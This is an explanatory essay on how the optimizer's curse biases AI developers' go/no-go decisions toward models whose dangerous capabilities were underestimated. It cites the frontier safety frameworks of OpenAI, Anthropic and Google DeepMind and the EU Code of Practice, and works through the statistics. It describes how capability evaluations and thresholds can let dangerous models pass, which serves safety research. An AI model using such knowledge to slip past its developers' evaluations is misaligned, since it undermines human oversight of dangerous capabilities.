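# The optimizer's curse in go/no-go decisions based on predicted dangerous capabilities

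## How developers use predicted capabilities to decide whether to proceed

Options chosen because their estimates look good tend to turn out worse than estimated, an effect called the optimizer's curse. It can affect any choice based on imperfect estimates, including an AI developer's go/no-go decisions about whether to proceed with a training run, a saved version of a model or a release. A developer that proceeds only where it predicts little danger will tend to proceed with the models whose danger it underestimated, even if its predictions are right on average. Support for the effect comes from theory, simulation and experiments with ordinary accuracy scores. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of it in real decisions about dangerous capabilities.

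Suppose a developer plans four training runs. Before starting any of them it predicts how good each resulting model will be at something dangerous, say helping a person with little training to build a biological weapon. It puts the prediction on a scale where 50 marks the most it will accept without further safeguards, and it goes ahead with the runs that it expects to come in below 50. The numbers here are invented:

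| Run | Predicted danger | Decision | Actual danger | Predicted minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | go | 44 | −2 |
| B | 47 | go | 54 | −7 |
| C | 54 | no-go | 48 | +6 |
| D | 57 | no-go | 54 | +3 |

The prediction errors average zero across the four runs, so the developer is not too optimistic overall. But the two runs that went ahead are on average 4.5 points more dangerous than predicted, and run B exceeds the threshold. Both overestimates are among the runs the developer stopped, and in practice nobody would discover them because those models would not exist. These four runs are made up and prove nothing, and another four could show the opposite pattern. The optimizer's curse is the claim that, on average, the runs that go ahead are more dangerous than predicted.

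### Tests, thresholds and elicitation

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could enable serious harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for severe risks, gives biological weapons as an example. The tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release, and include questions on how to fix failed laboratory procedures. Some of OpenAI's tests run automatically. Others, which it calls deep dives, can involve experts who attack the model by hand, or studies in a real laboratory.

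Developers compare the results with a threshold, the level of danger above which they will not proceed without further safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, surveys twelve developers' published safety policies and lists such thresholds among their shared elements. Most thresholds are described in words rather than numbers. For example, a model crosses OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry when it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. No test measures this directly, so OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for its automated tests. A model that achieves these scores may have reached the level described in words.

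A score also depends on how hard the testers try. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability in a test, through prompting, tools or further training. OpenAI tests with the most capable settings, a variant of the model that rarely refuses, and its best scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps). It still regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in real use. If a score of 48 is a lower bound, it is weak evidence that the model's ability is below an upper limit of 50. OpenAI says that it allows for this uncertainty in its assessments.

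### What a developer knows at each decision

In this section, a candidate is any planned training run, partly trained model or finished model that faces a go/no-go decision. The evidence about a candidate changes a good deal between planning and the end of training.

At the start of a training run there is no model to test. The developer has its plans for computing power and data, the scores of earlier models, whatever trend connects them, and perhaps some smaller runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described how the company held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it did smaller-scale training and tests. The next month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before *continuing* any such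 run at the frontier. On that view, a developer decides whether to train repeatedly over the course of a run, with a little more evidence each time.

A checkpoint is a saved state of a model during or after training. One run can produce many, and the developer chooses which to keep and build on. Developers can test a checkpoint directly, but thorough tests are slow. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval pushed its teams to test frequently rather than comprehensively. Checks on individual checkpoints are therefore often light. Google DeepMind reviews checkpoints after a round of post-training (the later stage of training that turns a raw model into a usable one) to decide whether the new version has gained enough ability to need a full assessment. The evidence includes the model's origin, its size and its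 scores on general benchmarks, so the developer may be inferring how dangerous the model is from its other abilities.

By the time of deployment, the developer can have a full set of tests, sometimes with outside testers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external release. A model that is good at AI research could do a lot of damage even if it is never released externally. Most of what remains unknown at release concerns the future, including better scaffolds, more determined users and later updates.

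### Where forecasts enter the rules

The European Union explicitly asks for forecasts in the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), which companies with the most advanced general-purpose models can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. Companies that sign the Code divide each major risk into tiers, which work much like thresholds. Under Measure 1.1, they must estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier that any of their existing models has reached. They can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must include their assumptions and uncertainties. They can also draw on aggregate forecasts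 and surveys made with other companies, but an error in a pooled forecast would affect every company that relies on it.

Signatories must also try to learn from models already in use, partly to improve these timelines. The Code's taskforce of signatories took up the subject on 17 July 2026, when the AI Office discussed how information about real-world use could supplement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. METR (2025) has drafted a sample framework, based mainly on the Code, with a separate section for the timelines.

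Forecasts affect the decision to proceed more directly than a timeline alone when they determine which models a company tests, and when. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to release. For models still in development, OpenAI selects a checkpoint to bring under the framework if its forecasts and threat models suggest a severe risk before release. Models that it forecasts to reach its "Critical" level, meaning a qualitatively new kind of threat, need extra safeguards during development even if no one outside the company will use them. For a model already at that level, the listed response is to halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. A forecast that is too low could therefore lead to harm early, by leaving a checkpoint untested.

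Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) builds a forecast into its warning thresholds. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a severe risk. It also sets an "alert threshold" for each level, meant to give warning if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. The gap between the two is a safety buffer, and how large it needs to be depends on how fast models improve between assessments. Google DeepMind says it may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds if progress makes the buffer inadequate.

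Anthropic has put a forecast into the definition of a threshold. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, gives two ways to cross the threshold for automated AI research. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, likely because of automated research. For that, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to the research and the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three generations of models.

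Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a baseline year, which makes a ninefold "effective scaleup". Double that rate is 81-fold (9 × 9). The expected baseline describes a world without AI systems working as researchers, so it becomes harder to observe as more of them do. Because doubling the rate squares the baseline, errors in it grow quickly. If the right figure is ninefold and Anthropic estimates twelvefold, the threshold rises from 81 to 144, and a year of hundredfold progress no longer meets it. Progress has to double the higher of the two baselines, so overestimating either can raise the threshold, but underestimating one can't lower it below double the other. Anthropic acknowledges in its change log that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

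When a model crosses the threshold, work does not stop automatically. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and decide what to do next. The board and an oversight trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has such a model, or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic promises to wait until it matches their precautions. Both conditions also involve forecasts about other companies' models.

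### The decision and the margin

Under the EU Code's go/no-go rule (Commitment 4), a company sets measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached, and explains how it uses them to judge whether the risk is acceptable. It proceeds only if the risk is acceptable. It must also act if it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable, so a forecast can delay a model that passes current tests.

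The judgment has to include a safety margin, which is the gap between the highest acceptable forecast and the threshold. The Code doesn't set a number for it. The margin must suit the risk and allow for capability gains after the assessment, weak elicitation, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" and safeguards that people get around. Historical accuracy is the factor closest to the optimizer's curse, and its effect depends on which assessments a company counts. In the four-run example, the average error across all four runs is zero, which would suggest no correction, but across the two that went ahead it is an underestimate of 4.5 points.

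Anthropic's original 2023 policy included a sixfold buffer in scale between the models it tested and the threshold. The company dropped the figure in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluations could not yet support confident predictions of how large the buffer should be. Its policy page still includes an admission from that month that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the buffer, and that staff had relied instead on "empirical observations and rough predictions" (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic considered the risk minimal as long as capabilities improve fairly smoothly with scale, and added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

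OpenAI starts with automated tests. If a model's scores stay under the indicative thresholds, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks High capability and recommend no further action. The committee can also ask for a deep dive, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Google DeepMind examines a model more closely when it reaches an alert threshold, involving internal and external experts as needed. If the reviewers find that the model is still far from the critical level and the risks are acceptable, the company may move the alert threshold. The company considers a model acceptable for further development and deployment if it has reached none of the framework's capability levels.

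It makes sense to focus expert review on models with worrying scores, but experts are then more likely to correct scores that are too high than scores that are too low, because a model whose score is too low may never reach them. How often this happens at either company is not public, and both leave room for judgment beyond the scores.

All these texts are recent and likely to change. The newest version listed on Google DeepMind's public policy page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, is 3.1, from April 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out how the company's practices fit European and Californian law. It did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described at the time as still the foundation. By August, however, OpenAI was promising to revise the Preparedness Framework.

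### Forecasts, finished tests and their errors

Some of these decisions rest on forecasts about models that nobody has trained yet, and others on finished tests of existing models. A developer can reduce the error in a test by repeating it, lengthening it or trying harder to elicit the model's capabilities, but some error remains. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its finished model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the AI research threshold then in force, but conceded that confidence on this point was getting harder to reach and required more subjective judgments than the company liked. In August, after OpenAI had tested its Astra model for several days, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said only that the company "cannot rule out" Critical ability in cyberattacks. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the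 model had this ability.

The same terms apply to both kinds of decision. A candidate's true danger is the score it would get if its dangerous capability were measured perfectly. A forecast is any estimate of true danger made before the decision, whether from scaling trends, earlier models or test results. The error is the forecast minus the true danger, so a negative error is an underestimate.

Forecasts can be wrong because of bias or variance, which call for different remedies. Bias is the average error over many candidates. If a developer's forecasts are all 3 points too low, its bias is −3, and once it knows this it can add 3 to every forecast. Variance measures how much the errors scatter around their average, and is the mean of their squared distances from that average. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to picture because it is in the same units as the scores. A developer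 whose errors are +6 half the time and −6 the other half has no bias, a variance of 36 and a standard deviation of 6, so adding a constant to its forecasts won't help.

The same numbers can be used in a larger example, in which a developer has many candidates and the threshold is 50. The candidates' true danger has a standard deviation of 8 points. The forecasts are unbiased, and their errors have a standard deviation of 6 points and are unrelated to true danger and to one another. True danger and the forecast errors are both normally distributed, so about two-thirds of the forecasts are within 6 points of the true danger and about 95% are within 12. The candidates' average danger depends on how close to the threshold the developer is working.

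This setup is more favorable than reality in some respects, because real danger does not fit on one scale and weak elicitation mostly causes underestimates. The reason to assume zero bias is that any underestimate among the candidates that pass must then come from the selection.

When errors are unrelated to the true scores, their variances add, so the variance of the forecasts is 8² + 6² = 64 + 36 = 100. The forecasts therefore have a standard deviation of 10 points, compared with 8 for the true scores, and 36% of their variance is error.

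A candidate with a true danger of 56 gets a forecast below 50 if its error is lower than −6, which is more than one standard deviation below zero. This happens about 16% of the time. The chance is about 31% at a true danger of 53 and about 2% at 62. A candidate with a true danger of 44 has the same 16% chance of an error in the other direction, which would put its forecast above 50 and stop it unnecessarily. The developer sees only the forecasts, so it can't tell whether a forecast of 47 belongs to a candidate at 44 or one at 56, and under the simple rule both go ahead.

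## Why the chosen option tends to look better than it is

A developer often has several candidates, such as checkpoints from the same run, and can choose the one with the lowest forecast of dangerous capabilities. Usually that forecast is the lowest partly because the candidate is safer than the others and partly because the forecast underestimates its dangerous capabilities.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the optimizer's curse in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper about decision analysis. In decision analysis, an analyst estimates what each option is worth and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler defined an option's true value as what the analyst would find with unlimited time and money, which is close to the idea of true danger. They showed that people who follow the analyst's recommendations should expect to be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is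 unbiased.

### The proof

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) sets out the argument in a few lines. The chosen option is the one with the highest estimate, and the best option is the one with the highest true value. They may be the same, but the decision maker can't know.

The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, because the decision maker picked the highest. Its true value is at most the best option's true value, because nothing is better than the best. Subtracting true values from estimates gives:

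chosen option's estimate − its true value ≥ best option's estimate − its true value

We can now average both sides over all possible errors. Which option is best depends only on the true values, so the best option's estimate is as unbiased as any other. The right-hand side therefore averages zero, and the left-hand side averages zero or more. The left-hand average is above zero whenever there is some chance that errors will make another option's estimate the highest.

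The proof assumes only that the estimates are unbiased and that the decision maker picks the option with the highest one. It doesn't require normal distributions, independent errors or equally noisy estimates. But it doesn't show how large the disappointment will be.

For danger, the inequalities reverse because lower is better. The chosen candidate's forecast is no higher than the truly safest candidate's, and its true danger is at least as high. The forecast minus the true danger therefore averages zero or less, so choosing the lowest forecast tends to select underestimates. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) gives the same result for costs. When a decision maker minimizes estimated cost, the estimate for the chosen decision is too low on average.

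### Three options

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero. Their estimates are unbiased, with independent normal errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, but the chosen option is still worth zero, so the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. It rises from 0.56 with two options to 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten, and each additional option adds less than the one before.

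Identical options are the worst case, because the winner owes its position entirely to luck. Smith and Winkler also spread the three true values apart, to see how quickly the disappointment fades, but they got the numbers wrong. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, explained that their simulation contained an error, which a consultant named Tim Nieman had pointed out. The separation here is the distance from each true value to the next, in standard deviations of the estimates:

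| Separation | Disappointment, 2006 version | Disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a separation of 1.0, the correct figure is about two and a half times the original one. The effect still shrinks as the options differ more, but much more slowly than the 2006 paper suggested. The uncorrected numbers still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's notes.

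### The best of K candidates

These examples use fixed true values. A developer is more likely to have some idea of how much candidates vary in general, as in the worked example. There, the standard deviation is 8 points for true danger, 6 for the forecast error and 10 for the forecasts. Suppose the developer draws four candidates from this population and chooses the one with the lowest forecast.

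The lowest of four draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations below the mean. The winning forecast is therefore on average 10.3 points below the candidates' average danger. Error accounts for 36% of the variance of the forecasts (36 out of 100), and with normal distributions it also accounts, on average, for 36% of any forecast's distance from the mean. So about 3.7 of the 10.3 points are error, and the other 6.6 are real. The general formula for K candidates is:

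expected underestimate = (error variance ÷ standard deviation of the forecasts) × expected maximum of K standard normal draws

The formula can use the maximum even though it concerns the lowest forecast, because the normal distribution is symmetric. In the worked example, the first factor is 36 ÷ 10 = 3.6, and the second is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. Multiplying the two factors gives underestimates of about 3.7 points for four candidates and 6.4 for sixteen.

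*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives this formula for language-model systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version with the best test score. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives an equivalent formula for choosing among models. Hu and Tang point out that the real part of the gain follows the breeder's equation, which breeders use to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit. They also warn against approximating the second factor as the square root of 2 ln K, a common shortcut that gives 1.67 instead of 1.03 for four candidates.

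Suppose the average candidate has a true danger of 60. The lowest of four forecasts then averages 49.7, just under the threshold of 50, while the chosen candidate's true danger averages 53.4. With sixteen candidates, the lowest forecast averages 42.3 and the chosen candidate's true danger averages 48.7. Going from four candidates to sixteen therefore makes the chosen model 4.7 points safer on average, but the forecast exaggerates the improvement because it falls by 7.4 points. Comparing more candidates is still a good idea in this setup, as long as decision-makers allow for the lowest forecast being too low.

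The size of the underestimate depends on the noise and on how much the candidates really differ. These are the expected underestimates for some other values, all in points:

| Spread of true danger | Forecast error | 2 candidates | 4 candidates | 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 6 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| 8 | 12 | 5.6 | 10.3 | 17.6 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.2 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
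| 16 | 6 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.7 |

Halving the error from 6 points to 3 cuts the underestimate by about 70%, because the errors are smaller and have less influence on which candidate is chosen. If the error stays at 6 points but the candidates are nearly alike, with a true spread of only 2 points, the underestimate when choosing among four rises to 5.9 points. Checkpoints from one run may well be this similar.

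The candidates' forecasts may also share some error, which weakens the optimizer's curse. Shared error moves every forecast in a comparison up or down by the same amount, so it can't affect which one is lowest. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one option is overestimated, and the decision maker will then pick an overestimated one. If the errors always agree, the chance is 50% and the expected disappointment is zero.

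The formula should include only candidate-specific error, the part that differs from one candidate to the next. If half of the error variance in the worked example were shared, the candidate-specific variance would be 18, and the forecasts being compared would have a standard deviation of about 9.1 points (the square root of 64 + 18). The expected underestimate for four candidates would drop from 3.7 points to 2.0. Shared error still matters, because a developer that has misjudged a whole family of models by 5 points will be 5 points off whichever one it picks.

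### From oil leases to the optimizer's curse

Oil companies ran into the problem decades before it had its present name. Atlantic Richfield once won every drilling lease it bid on in a sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, three of its employees, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, had the job of preventing a repeat. Their 1971 paper introduced the "winner's curse".

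*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) explains the idea with a lease worth the same to every bidder. Each company gets an estimate from its own experts. Even if the estimates are right on average, the company with the highest one tends to bid the most and win. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) supported the argument with a formal model in which a company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose the ones it has undervalued. Its estimates can be correct on average across all tracts and still be too high for the ones it wins. Good information doesn't necessarily help a company win. Arbuzov calculates that if ten bidders each bid what they think the lease is worth, one with a perfect estimate wins only about once in five hundred auctions, because all nine others have to guess low.

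The auction records fit this account, though they are open to other readings. In the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. Thaler thinks this is consistent with a winner's curse but doesn't prove that anyone behaved irrationally. Walter Mead, Asbjorn Moseidjord and Philip Sorensen later examined 1,223 Gulf of Mexico leases issued between 1954 and 1969. They found that 62% were dry and that the average loss per lease was $192,128 in present value. Kenneth Hendricks, Robert Porter and Bryan Boudreau analyzed the same sales with a different discount rate and different price assumptions, and concluded that the companies had made money. Even so, 12 of the 18 companies or groups they studied would have earned more by bidding less. The median bidder would have done best by bidding 68% of what it actually bid.

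Thaler distinguishes a winner who loses money from one who gets less than the experts estimated. An AI developer choosing among its own candidates has no rival bidders, so only the second problem carries over. Keith Brown described that problem in 1974 for investment projects within a single firm. If a firm considers many projects and goes ahead with a few, the chosen projects' revenues will tend to fall short of the projections, even if the projections are unbiased for the full set. In 1984 J. R. Harrison and J. G. March called the difference between result and estimate "postdecision surprise", and showed that it becomes a problem when uncertainty is high or there are many alternatives. In Thaler's example, a university department that interviews more applicants for a post will hire a better person, but that person is also more likely to fall short of what the department expected.

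Smith and Winkler cite the 1971 paper by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, as well as Brown's and Harrison and March's, so they contributed the general theorem, the name and a proposed remedy more than the discovery itself. Others apparently had the idea around the same time. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes a paper with much of the same content that the post's author had co-written. That paper, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", came out a year after Smith and Winkler's, and only three works had cited it in 20 years.

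### How it differs from optimism

People often blame disappointing results on optimistic forecasts. In a 1987 survey of financial officers at large American companies, 80% said that revenue forecasts for proposed investments were too high. 37% of respondents thought this was intentional, and 36% blamed inexperience. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, argues that selection could make forecasts seem too high even if forecasters were honest and competent, because a company sees results only for the projects it adopts.

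Auctions of coin jars help separate the two explanations. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson ran 48 of them with business students at Boston University, using jars of coins or other objects that were each worth $8. According to Thaler, the students' average estimate was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so winners lost about $2 on average. The people with the highest guesses overpaid even though the group's estimates were far too low on average. Similarly, a developer could slightly overestimate danger on average and still underestimate it for the candidate it chooses.

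Optimism biases every forecast, including those for rejected options. If all the forecasts in the worked example were 3 points too low, choosing the best of four would make the chosen candidate's forecast another 3.7 points too low, for a total of 6.7. Adding 3 points to every forecast would remove the optimism but not the selection effect, because the same candidate would still be chosen.

Real records seldom allow such a clean division. Rasmusen cites an internal World Bank comparison in which the projected return on projects averaged 17% in 1968 and rose to 29% by 1980. Later estimates of the actual returns averaged 16% and showed no similar rise. Selection can explain why the projections were too high, but it doesn't obviously explain why they kept climbing, and Rasmusen mentions that an executive who favored more lending may have driven the trend. In another study, which found almost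 no disappointment, one large company's forecasts for 57 new products and processes developed between 1960 and 1965 were too optimistic in 26 cases, too pessimistic in 25 and within 10% in the other six. Rasmusen suggests that the decade's unusual economic growth could have made reasonable forecasts look pessimistic, which may be right but is an explanation after the fact.

### When the effect changes the choice

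A disappointing choice isn't necessarily a wrong one. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate the overestimate of the chosen option from regret, which is the value lost by not choosing the truly best option. They connect the two with an identity:

overestimate of the chosen option = (winning estimate − true value of the best option) + regret

In Smith and Winkler's example with three identical options, the overestimate is 0.85 and the regret is zero, because every choice is equally good. At a separation of 1.0, the overestimate is 0.54. The 2006 paper incorrectly gives 0.22, which matches the gap between the winning estimate and the best option's true value, so the simulation may have used that value instead of the chosen option's. The other 0.32 of the overestimate is regret, from the 27% of cases in which the decision maker picks the wrong option.

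Some regret is unavoidable with noisy estimates. A developer who knew about the optimizer's curse would still choose the same candidate if all the candidates came from the same population and their forecasts were equally noisy. Error makes up the same expected share of each forecast's distance from the average, so correcting for this error pulls all the forecasts toward the average without changing their order. The candidate with the lowest forecast is still the best bet, but the developer is wrong about how safe it is. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, uncorrected estimates generally did best at keeping regret low, although they often predicted the chosen option's performance poorly.

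When some forecasts are noisier than others, the candidate with the lowest forecast can have a higher expected danger than another candidate. Suppose again that the average true danger is 60 with a spread of 8 points. Candidate A has a forecast of 44 with the usual error of 6 points. Candidate B has been tested much more thoroughly and has a forecast of 46 with an error of only 2 points. About 36% of A's distance from the average is probably error, so its expected true danger is 49.8 (60 − 0.64 × 16). For B the share of error is only about 6%, and the expected true danger is 46.8, so the developer should choose B. A developer that simply takes the lowest forecast will tend to favor candidates it knows less about.

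The choice can also change when one of the options has a known value. Rasmusen considers a manager who can keep a current policy worth exactly 100 or adopt a new one. New policies are worth 90 on average, with a standard deviation of 15, and the errors in their estimates also have a standard deviation of 15. The manager should then adopt a new policy only if its estimate is at least 110. A policy estimated at 105 is probably worse than the current one. The new policy has to look better by this margin because the current policy's value is known. If that value were also an uncertain estimate from the same pool, no margin would be needed.

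A developer would face the same problem if it had a model with a well-established danger of 52 and wanted to replace it with a safer one. If new candidates average 60, a forecast of 50 corresponds to an expected true danger of 53.6, so the replacement would probably be more dangerous than the existing model. The switch would make sense only if the forecast were below 47.5. The threshold of 50 is also fixed, and a forecast can fall on the wrong side of it even with only one candidate.

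## Why passing a risk threshold favours underestimates

A developer that judges each candidate on its own still tends to let underestimates through. A candidate passes if its forecast is below the threshold, which can happen because the candidate is safe or because the forecast is too low.

In the worked example, a candidate with a true danger of 56 has a 16% chance of getting a forecast below 50. Every forecast that lets it pass is more than 6 points too low, and the average one is 9.2 points too low. Hu and Tang give the general result that if a candidate is one standard deviation of forecast error on the wrong side of the threshold, its error averages zero across all forecasts but about 1.53 standard deviations across the forecasts that get it accepted.

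A candidate whose true danger is 44 passes unless its forecast is more than 6 points too high. The gate removes only these largest overestimates, so the forecasts that pass are on average 1.7 points too low. Whatever the true danger, removing the highest errors leaves errors that average less than zero.

Scientific publishing applies a similar threshold, since journals and readers favor statistically significant results, which are estimates so far from zero that chance alone would rarely produce them. In *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, van Zwet and Cator (2020) plotted more than a million test statistics from medical papers published between 1976 and 2019, and strikingly few were insignificant. They proved that selecting for significance exaggerates effects even if every estimate is unbiased. The exaggeration is worse when the real effect is small compared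 with the noise, and when the threshold is stricter.

The usual error bars also become unreliable. Van Zwet and Cator showed that if a study had less than a 50% chance of reaching significance and reached it anyway, its 95% confidence interval contains the true value less than 95% of the time. Similarly, when the candidate at 56 passes, a 95% range around its forecast includes the true danger only 84% of the time.

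The bias from this kind of selection can be large. According to *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020), a randomized trial with median power (the chance of detecting a real effect) that reaches significance can be expected to overstate the effect by a factor of 2.9. Journals select for large effects, whereas developers select for low danger, so the same process leads developers to underestimate danger.

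### The size of the underestimate

The average error among passing candidates depends on the pool, meaning all the candidates assessed at the gate. If there is only one candidate, the pool is the range of candidates it could have been, given what the developer knew before making the forecast.

Passing candidates have lower forecasts than the pool as a whole. In the worked example, error again accounts for 36% of the gap on average. The size of the gap comes from the standard formula for a normal distribution with its upper end cut off. Together they give:

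average underestimate among passing candidates = (error variance ÷ total standard deviation) × φ(z) ÷ Φ(z)

The total standard deviation is the standard deviation of the forecasts, so the first factor is 36 ÷ 10 = 3.6, the same as when choosing the lowest of several forecasts. The value z is the threshold minus the pool's average forecast, divided by the total standard deviation, so it is negative if the threshold is below the average. φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z, which is also the share of candidates that pass. The average passing forecast is φ(z) ÷ Φ(z) total standard deviations below the pool's average.

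Arbuzov derives the matching formula for the true quality of the candidates a gate admits. Medical researchers call the effect regression to the mean. Barnett, van der Pols and Dobson (2005) note in *Regression to the mean* that it becomes more noticeable as measurement error grows, and when researchers follow up only people selected on a first measurement.

Suppose the pool's average true danger is 40. The threshold is then one total standard deviation above the average forecast, so z = 1. φ(1) is 0.242 and Φ(1) is 0.841, so their ratio is 0.288 and the average underestimate is 3.6 × 0.288, about 1.0 point. If the average true danger is 60, z = −1. φ(−1) is also 0.242, but Φ(−1) is only 0.159, so the ratio is 1.525 and the average underestimate is about 5.5 points. The passing forecasts then average 44.7, but those candidates' true danger averages 50.2, which is over the threshold.

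The table adds the shares of wrong decisions, calculated numerically from the joint distribution of forecasts and true danger:

| Pool's average true danger | Candidates that pass | Average underestimate among them | Passing candidates over the threshold | Stopped candidates under the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 84% | 1.0 | 4% | 53% |
| 45 | 69% | 1.8 | 10% | 36% |
| 50 | 50% | 2.9 | 20% | 20% |
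| 55 | 31% | 4.1 | 36% | 10% |
| 60 | 16% | 5.5 | 53% | 4% |

The threshold and the quality of the forecasts are the same in every row. Only the candidates become more dangerous down the table, which makes a pass much weaker evidence that a model is under the threshold. A developer that checked its gate when the average was 40 would find that 96% of the models it passed were actually under the threshold. Once the average reached 60, only 47% would be, so the earlier record would be a poor guide.

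Among the models that pass, the most dangerous tend to be the ones whose forecasts were furthest off, which the overall averages don't show. When the pool's average is 60, forecasts are 8.0 points too low on average for passing candidates whose true capability is over the threshold, compared with 2.6 points for those under it.

The drop in the pass rate from 84% to 16% gives the developer one warning. But a company might miss this if it makes only a few of these decisions a year, or if its teams adjust a stopped candidate and resubmit it until it passes.

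Even in a dangerous pool, with an average of 60, the gate stops about 90% of the candidates that are over the threshold. The number of dangerous candidates that pass rises from 31 per thousand at an average of 40 to a peak of about 110 near 54, then falls to 19 at 70. However, a company determined to release something from a pool with an average of 70 would be choosing from the 23 candidates per thousand that pass, and more than four in five of those are over the threshold.

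### What a particular forecast means

Passing forecasts are too low on average, but those above the pool's average are probably too high. Suppose again that the pool's average is 40, and a candidate passes with a forecast of 47. About 36% of the 7-point difference is probably error, so the expected true danger is 44.5. About 41% of passing candidates have forecasts above 40, and these are on average 1.7 points too high, while the other 59% are on average 2.9 points too low. The overall underestimate is therefore 1.0 points. When the pool's average is 60, every passing forecast is below it and so is probably too low.

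This is consistent with the earlier result that, at any given level of true danger, the forecasts that pass are too low on average, because that result holds the true danger fixed and this one holds the forecast fixed. Van Zwet and Cator show that an estimate can be unbiased for each true value and still be predictably wrong for each estimated value. The developer knows the forecast but not the true danger, so the average for a given forecast is more useful to it.

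Estimating the true danger of a candidate that passes requires knowing something about the pool it came from. If the pool's average is 40, a candidate with a forecast just under the threshold of 50 has an expected true danger of 46.4 and a 23% chance of being over the threshold. If the pool's average is 60, the expected true danger is 53.6 and the chance is 77%. In the more dangerous pool, the lowest forecasts tend to be the largest underestimates, but the candidates with those forecasts are still the safest on average. A forecast of 40 in that pool is probably about 7 points too low, which puts the expected true danger at 47.

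### Safe candidates that the gate stops

Forecasts for stopped candidates, by contrast, tend to be too high, by an average of 5.5 points when the pool's average is 40 and 1.0 point when it is 60. In the safer pool, which averages 40, 53% of the stopped candidates are actually under the threshold, so most stops there are mistakes.

These mistakes cost money and deprive users of any benefit the model would have brought. Willison (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who argues that a developer earns back much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay shortens that period. Anthropic cited both kinds of mistake in 2024, when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance. It wrote that such tests could miss emerging risks or be overly conservative compared with the real threshold of concern.

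Wrongful stops may also lead staff to loosen the gate. If they learn that about half of the models they held back were harmless, they have a reasonable argument for doing so. The argument is strongest when the pool of models is safe, but a gate loosened then will be too loose if the next generation is more dangerous.

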